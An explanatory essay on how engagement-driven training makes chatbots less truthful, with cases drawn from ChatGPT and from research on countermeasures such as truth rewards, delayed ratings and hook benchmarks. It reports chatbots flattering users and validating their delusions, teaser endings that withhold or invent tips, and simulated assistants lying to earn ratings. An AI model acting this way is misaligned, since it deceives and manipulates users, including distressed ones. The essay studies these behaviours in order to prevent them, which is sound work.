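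User preferences had shaped GPT-4o before then. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes training on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Employees called this training LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Pre-release versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the choices in later updates because the model was so popular, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make it unsafe.

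Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe false claims that ChatGPT made while validating users. It told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and a corporate recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was the default for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of what they describe over the spring and summer. The cases also can't show which reward, if any, produced a particular claim, because language models make false statements for many other reasons.

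In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Endings that hint at a withheld tip

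In early March 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, users began complaining on Reddit about how ChatGPT ended its answers. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* quotes a response about wolf cuts, a shaggy hairstyle, which warned that "one very specific mistake stylists make" could ruin the cut but did not name the mistake. PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) quotes another offering to reveal "the one big NYC condo tax deduction many owners miss."

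PCWorld's writer at first welcomed the change. The repeated "Would you like me to…" in older versions had felt like a demand for an answer, while the new offers were easy to ignore. Even so, the writer accepted most of them.

If stylists really do make such a mistake, the teaser withholds something without lying, as in the earlier example about a lion's roar. If there is no such mistake, or it hardly matters, the teaser is false as well as incomplete. According to MediaCat UK, some users claimed that the promised information did not exist or never arrived, but these anecdotes don't show how often that happened.

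A teaser can also make the next answer less truthful. A chatbot can write that there is one big deduction without having chosen one. If the user asks, it then has to supply something that fits the description, and may present an ordinary deduction as a little-known secret or invent a deduction. An auditor would need to request the tip, check whether it is true, and judge whether it is as important as the teaser suggested.

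Open offers of more information are easier to defend, because the user can see what is on offer and decline. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, the writer asks what a heart valve replacement is and gets a complete answer. ChatGPT then offers to explain what the operation feels like, its risks, its survival rates, and which famous people have had it. Of the four topics, the risks have the best claim to a place in the original answer, but the writer spent half an hour reading about the celebrities.

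On 16 March OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces teaser-style phrasing", and gave examples including "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". OpenAI did not explain in that entry where the phrasing came from.

### Whether an engagement reward caused the endings

No public evidence ties the endings to an engagement reward. Commentators mostly argued from the companies' likely motives. TechRadar's writer was convinced the endings were meant to prolong conversations, and PCWorld's writer thought AI companies wanted to keep people chatting so they would renew their subscriptions. MediaCat UK pointed to advertising, since better retention would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers. It also suggested that the pattern might have emerged by itself if people in testing had often responded to such hooks. OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat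 UK's request for comment.

The timing makes the advertising theory somewhat plausible, since OpenAI had begun testing advertisements with some American users on 9 February, a month before the complaints. But OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, and a company can have a motive to lengthen conversations without training its model to do so. Longer conversations also cost OpenAI more in computing power.

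The most useful outside evidence points to the system prompt instead. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post from March 2026, reports tests of several models without any system prompt. The first test used the question "How can I rake my yard?", which had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. None of the 450 answers from GPT-5 models ended with a teaser. If 1% of answers ended with a teaser, a sample of that size would include at least one about 99% of the time.

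The second test used 864 answers from eight OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models to varied questions. A language model judge flagged three answers as bait, but the post's author read them and disagreed. On the website, the author could still get a teaser for the raking question on 16 March but not on 17 March. The habit also seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once and then disappear from all of them, which would make sense if they shared an instruction. The author pieced together that history from Twitter posts and calls it speculative.

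The zero also depends on what counts as bait. The test counted offers to do extra related work separately, and some models made them often even without a system prompt. These offers appeared in 19% of answers from GPT-5.3 and 71% from GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 6% from Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's own examples of teaser-style phrasing include "If you want…", which could introduce such an offer. So the models had evidently learned to offer more, and the system prompt may have turned plain offers into teasing ones.

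The speed of the correction is weak evidence about the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI used the system prompt to reduce flattery that it attributed to training. A prompt can also bring out a tendency that reinforcement learning created, as the post's author acknowledges. To settle the matter, OpenAI would need to publish the prompt from early March and compare how the training rewards scored the same answers with and without a teaser.

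### What OpenAI says it optimises for, and the later models

The commentators' claims conflict with OpenAI's public position that it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. OpenAI set out that position in August 2025, when it also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which suggests that longer conversations weren't its only goal. It said it had changed how it used feedback since the GPT-4o episode, but didn't explain what it had changed.

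The statement still allows OpenAI to pursue return visits, another kind of engagement, which it does track. HH had done well on that measure, and the October memo set a target for daily users. A company can therefore follow its stated policy on time spent and still favour a flattering model that people return to. HH's results suggest that flattery, like usefulness, can bring people back.

Later models seem to have continued the March correction. In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default and said that it asks "fewer unnecessary follow-up questions" and gives more direct answers. In August it promised that an updated GPT-5.6 would be more factually reliable and give more focused answers. GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October, can begin an answer while it is still working and add further findings without another prompt.

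These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own product, and they give no rates. They suggest that teasers are less common in late 2026 than in early March. Independent audits that count engagement hooks could measure how often GPT-6 still produces them.

Some invitations to continue now come from the interface. In October OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding tool, that predicts the user's next message and puts it in the message box, and the user can press Tab to accept it. These suggestions may well lengthen a session, but they don't require the answer to leave anything out.

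### How a reward for playfulness spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. This had nothing to do with engagement rewards, but OpenAI disclosed more about its cause than about the cause of the teaser endings. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the investigation of the model's verbal habits to cover them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

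The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 produced many more mentions of goblins. OpenAI then found that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that setting.

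The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explains some of the difference. OpenAI also compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of creatures, but they were apparently an easy way to sound playful.

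OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common in responses with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. The absolute increases could still be very different. If the share of Nerdy responses mentioning goblins doubled from 8% to 16%, the share elsewhere might double from 0.1% to 0.2%. But there were 39 times as many responses without the prompt, so a small increase there could reach many more users.

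OpenAI thinks the habit then grew stronger through training data. As the model mentioned creatures more often, some of those responses were used to train later models, which made them more likely to mention creatures too. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

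The evidence for the first part of this route is fairly strong, because OpenAI could compare reward scores directly and track the words with and without the prompt. The effect of recycled data is less certain, because the company found the words in the data but did not report training an otherwise identical model without them.

A goblin metaphor doesn't make an answer false, but the case matters here because a teaser or a flattering opening could spread in the same way. If a developer rewarded cliffhangers only in a storytelling mode, they might still appear in answers about medicine or tax. There is no evidence that ChatGPT's teasers arose like this.

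The habit persisted after OpenAI removed the original setting. The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to reduce the mentions.

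## Ways to keep an engaging chatbot truthful

To get rid of the goblins, OpenAI removed a reward, filtered its training data and added an instruction. Developers who want to keep an engaging chatbot truthful have similar options. They can restrict what it may say, reward it for truth, delay feedback until users know the consequences, or test for misleading behaviour before launch. Rewarding truth and delaying feedback have the best experimental results so far, but the researchers who tested them did not reward engagement at the same time.

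### Choosing only from sourced material

Google's animal bot could only choose from utterances supplied by its content providers, so training couldn't teach it to invent facts. This is the most reliable protection against invention, but it limits what the bot can talk about. If a user asks whether lions get toothache and nobody has collected a fact about lions' teeth, the bot has to say it doesn't know or change the subject, and training for engagement reinforces whichever keeps the user talking.

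A chatbot can have a source for every sentence and still bring up irrelevant facts. If facts about sharks get more replies than facts about lions, the policy can learn to bring up sharks.

The selection can also mislead. Suppose the collection contains the results of 20 trials of a food supplement, of which 18 found no benefit and two found some. If users respond more to good news, the policy will learn to mention only the two successes. A user who hears about only those two will probably conclude that the supplement works, although the bot has quoted both trials accurately. Developers could prevent this by storing the overall result, "18 of 20 trials found no benefit", as a single item that the bot can't split up, but somebody would have to write such a summary for every disputed subject.

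Many newer systems use a looser version of this remedy, in which a language model writes its own answer from retrieved documents. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on factual questions with and without such documents. On a benchmark called CRAG, documents raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct answers from 40.1% to 48.8%, but its share of false answers hardly changed, from 44.5% to 43.5%. The main other change was that it said "I don't know" less often, in about 8% of answers instead of 15%. On a harder benchmark, MuSiQue, its share of false answers rose from 64.7% to 73.0% with documents. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, benefited more, with false answers on CRAG falling from 48.1% to 38.4%. Documents help a model that would otherwise have guessed, but they can also lead it to answer when it should say it doesn't know.

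### Adding a reward for truth

Wei and colleagues then trained the models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a false answer. The middle value matters because it determines when guessing pays. If a model has probability c of being right, a guess earns

c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

on average. If a is the reward for "I don't know", guessing is better only when 2c − 1 is greater than a, which means when c is greater than (1 + a)/2. With a at 0, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a at −1, the model loses nothing by guessing, however unlikely it is to be right.

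The training method compares several answers to the same question. The model generates a group of answers, and each one gets the score

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Answers with positive scores become more likely. When most answers in the group are false, "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more common. It becomes rarer when most are correct, because it then scores below average. The model can therefore learn which questions to decline without anyone labelling them in advance.

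The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with retrieved documents. The second column is the confidence above which guessing is worthwhile, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Guessing pays above | Correct | "I don't know" | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
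| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The reported fall in hallucinations from 43.5% to 19.4% comes from the version with a reward of 0. Compared with the version that punished ignorance as heavily as falsehood, it gave 3.7 percentage points fewer correct answers and 20 points fewer false ones, which seems a good trade for most purposes. False answers also fell on benchmarks that the model hadn't trained on, including school mathematics, where they dropped from 16.3% to 12.7%.

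On MuSiQue, the trained model gave a false answer only 15.9% of the time, but it declined to answer about 69% of the questions. Few people would keep using a chatbot that declined so often.

The reward also depends on how the answers are checked. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model gave false answers only 3.6% of the time because it had almost stopped answering, and by their scoring it got almost no questions right.

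Their questions had known answers, but a chatbot often makes several claims in one response, some of which have no reference answer. A developer would have to split the response into claims and check each one. Otherwise, one invented claim could go unnoticed among four true ones.

### A weighted sum or a minimum standard

The simplest way to train a chatbot for both truth and engagement is to add the two rewards. Suppose a developer has three versions of an animal bot and scores each from 0 to 1 for engagement and for the share of its claims that are true.

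| Version | Engagement | True claims | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.745 |
| Lively | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.790 |
| Sensational | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.850 |

Averaging engagement and accuracy favours the sensational version, although one in ten of its claims is false, because it scores 0.20 higher than the lively version on engagement and only 0.08 lower on accuracy. If the developer instead considers only versions with at least 98% of their claims true, the lively version is the most engaging one left.

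The developer could also give accuracy more weight. The lively version wins if accuracy counts for more than 2.5 times as much as engagement, since 0.20 / 0.08 = 2.5. But if more training then produced a version with an engagement score of 0.95 and the same 90% accuracy, the weight would have to be above 4.4. With a fixed weight, a sufficiently engaging falsehood can always make up for the loss of accuracy.

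A minimum standard can guide training as well as the choice between finished versions. Write E for engagement and T for the share of true claims. Training then maximises

E + λ(T − 0.98),

and the developer raises λ whenever T is below 0.98 and lowers it, though never below zero, when T is above. This is still a weighted sum, but the weight on truth grows until the bot meets the standard. Meta's limit on reward-model win rates is a different kind of safeguard, because it restricts how far training pursues the reward and sets no minimum for accuracy.

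A minimum accuracy for all claims combined can hide a serious problem in one subject. If a bot makes 10,000 claims, a 98% minimum allows 200 false ones. If 500 of the claims are about medicine and all 200 false ones are among them, 40% of the medical claims are false. Developers therefore need separate minimums for subjects where mistakes are dangerous.

Errors in checking matter too. If a checker misses half of all false claims, a bot that is 96% accurate will appear to meet the 98% standard. Training would then favour the kinds of falsehood that the checker misses, so people should regularly check a sample of the bot's claims themselves.

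LaMDA, Google's 2022 chatbot, combined a minimum standard for safety with a weighted sum that had no term for truth. But its developers also had people rate groundedness, or whether reliable sources support a response's claims about the outside world. They kept these ratings apart from those for interest and trained the model for each separately. Thoppilan and colleagues found that simply making the model larger improved conversation quality more than groundedness, a difference that a single combined score could have hidden.

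### Waiting until the user knows the outcome

The simulated shop assistants learned to lie because customers rated them before finding out what they had bought. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues also trained assistants on ratings given later. After the simulated customer made a choice, a language model simulated the outcome, such as finding that the new television lacked 8K resolution. The customer said which conversation was better only after this.

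To see why the delay matters, write s for the facts about the product and U(s) for what the purchase is worth to the customer if those are the facts. An immediate rating depends on

Σ b(s) U(s),

where b(s) is how likely the customer thinks s is after the conversation. The assistant can raise this number by changing what the customer believes. A delayed rating depends on

Σ P(s) U(s),

where P(s) is the probability that the simulator gives to s. If the simulator doesn't see the conversation, nothing that the assistant says can change P(s).

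Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot lies and makes the customer 90% sure that a television is suitable, a customer who rates the chatbot immediately expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chatbot answers honestly, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. Once the customer knows the outcome, the lie is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0.

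Liang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in their study with 200 participants. The value of a purchase ranges from −1 to 1, as before.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
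| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Delaying the ratings barely reduced participants' immediate satisfaction and greatly improved their purchases. Participants' first ratings of the assistant trained on delayed ratings also correlated with how well they had done, which wasn't true of the other assistant. The new training raised the model's average score on a set of general hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, although it had covered only shopping. However, participants chose from set questions and read prepared answers, so the study doesn't show how the assistants would do in free conversation.

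A simulator that makes mistakes can still reward a bad purchase. The method also needs an outcome that shows whether the claim was true. To expose the false claim that lions roar only under a full moon, the simulated outcome would have to include a correction, for example by a teacher, and the simulator would have to get the fact right.

### When learning from users' reactions works

A deployed chatbot could learn from what its users say after each task instead of from simulated outcomes. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this over much longer periods than most experiments cover. Each day, a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) tried to buy products in a simulated shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran this process 115 times in the shop, for up to a year at a time, and varied the judge.

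When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's exam score rose from 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score averaged 55 after a week and 27 after two. In a year-long version, the model also received the user's comments. Its score peaked at about 52 in the first week and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to judge each attempt from only the user's request and reaction. At first it scored politeness as approval. When one simulated shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left without the shoes they wanted, the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because they had trained on one to three failures of this kind.

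An improved judge ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict on the result. Four of the next five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 of the runs that used true outcomes. But by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Very few of the attempts they learned from were failures, so learning from failed attempts doesn't explain the decline. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when the judge knew the outcome, but Kongsilp didn't test whether this caused the decline.

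The approach failed sooner when users couldn't see the result. In a customer-service simulation, customers asked for changes to bookings or orders but had no access to the company's database. The judge correctly identified the customers' thanks, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed fell from 23% to 4%. The share still fell to 13% when the judge was given the true outcome, so mistaken thanks probably caused only part of the decline.

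All the users were simulated, both models were tiny by current standards, and the shopping model mostly learned to finish a purchase. Kongsilp measured whether tasks were completed, not whether statements were true. Still, the customer-service result suggests a limit that should apply to larger chatbots too, because a chatbot that interprets users' reactions better still can't learn from them what the users never knew.

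### Testing for engagement hooks

A developer can also check a chatbot for engagement hooks, which are tactics that go beyond what the user asked for to prolong the conversation or bring the user back. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 969 opening messages. A third are real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest are rewritten versions of real messages. Claude Opus 4.6 checks each model's answers against up to nine requirements. The requirement on hooks covers cliffhangers, withheld information, attempts to make the user feel guilty for being away, invitations to return and phrases such as "I'm always here for you".

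The test runs 3,147 checks on each of 26 models. Grok-3, from February 2025, failed 67.3% of them, while Grok-4.7, from September 2026, failed 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra had the second-lowest failure rate, at 19.2%. These figures cover all nine requirements. The researchers chose messages that had already led at least one chatbot to misbehave, so the figures aren't rates for ordinary conversations.

Hooks are among the hardest behaviours to judge. Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 49.3% of the responses it checked, and GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of the same responses. In a small comparison with human annotators, Claude's verdicts matched theirs 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4's only 57.5%, although the annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time. Slightly rewording the user's message changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 cases. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed between judges, so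 the test is better for comparing models than for estimating how often one of them uses hooks.

The test could also miss the teaser endings that ChatGPT's users complained about. Huang and colleagues filtered out purely factual questions to focus on casual conversation, so a question about a tax deduction would probably not be included. They also sent each message without a system prompt, so the teasers would not have appeared if an instruction in the system prompt caused them, as outside tests suggest.

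Few of the nine requirements directly concern truth. One forbids a chatbot from inventing a personal life, and another forbids it from going along with a user's mistaken belief. A third requires it to say that it is an AI when a user seems to think it is a person. This third requirement was one of the two that models violated most often, at 63% across all models, and GPT-6 Astra violated it in 58.9% of the relevant checks. A chatbot could pass the check for hooks and still give false answers, so developers also need a factual test.

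DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests for manipulative behaviour with artificial prompts. According to *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), DarkBench's developers wrote example prompts by hand, expanded the set with a language model and had another model judge the responses. Artificial prompts can target behaviour that rarely shows up in chat logs, but they may not resemble what people actually type.

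Shi and colleagues also object that DarkBench doesn't show whether users notice the manipulation. They showed 34 people pairs of responses, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios. Participants readily noticed sexual role-play and commercial bias, but often missed flattery and wordiness or thought them normal for a chatbot. Some preferred the manipulative response because it was comforting or entertaining. The participants were all between 18 and 29 and had used chatbots recently, so less experienced users might notice even less. Developers who rely on user complaints will probably miss the subtler tactics.

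### Telling a useful question from a hook

One tactic Shi and colleagues list is "interaction padding", which includes excessive follow-up questions. Counting questions could measure it, but another audit shows that a lower count isn't always better.

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They sorted users' messages by whether they expressed distress, a request for help or a strong belief, and sorted the chatbots' responses into seven types. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of response to each kind of message.

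In one part of the data, 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks, and it asked fewer and fewer follow-up questions when they were distressed. Chu and colleagues treat this as a fault, because questions and disagreement can interrupt a harmful line of thought that a more accommodating chatbot would leave unchallenged. A test that counted every question as a tactic to keep users talking would have recorded the same change as an improvement.

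Neither interpretation is certain. GPT-4.1 could remember earlier sessions, so it may have had less to ask by the fourth week. The policy estimates also don't show whether fewer questions left the participants better or worse off.

For practical requests, a tester can ask whether the user's reply could change the answer. Suppose someone wants help with a party and the bot doesn't know whether six or thirty guests are coming. If both are equally likely, and a plan is worth 10 for the right number and 2 for the wrong one, a guess is worth 6 on average. If an extra turn costs the user 1, asking first is worth 9. In general, a question is worth asking if

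E[best value after the reply] − best value now > cost of a turn.

A teaser fails this test. If the bot already knows the tax deduction, the reply "yes, tell me" gives it no new information. The user gets an answer worth 9 a turn later instead of one worth 10 at once.

This calculation works less well for distressed users, because answering a question can help a person think even if the bot learns nothing from the reply. Testers would need to find out how these users are doing afterwards. Until they do, it would be safer to report the questions asked of distressed users separately than to count them as hooks.

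### Reporting accuracy beside engagement

When a company reports that a new version of its chatbot is more engaging, it should also report how accurate each version's claims are. An A/B test already produces the conversations needed to measure this. The company could randomly sample responses from both versions, split them into factual claims, and have people check each claim against sources without knowing which version made it. It would then publish each version's shares of true, false and uncheckable claims, and how often each version said it didn't know.

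The number of false claims per conversation matters as well as the percentage of claims that are false. Suppose the old version of a chatbot makes 10 claims per conversation, the new one makes 13 because its conversations are longer, and 2% of claims are false in both. The average number of false claims per conversation rises from 0.20 to 0.26, a 30% increase that a company would miss if it reported only the percentage.

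The cost is manageable for a large company. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false claims from 2% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need to check about 3,800 claims from each version, and somewhat more in practice because false claims tend to cluster within conversations. A random sample of that size could still miss a bot that misleads only a small group of users, so the company should check extra conversations about health and money, and extra conversations with users who seem distressed or unusually trusting.
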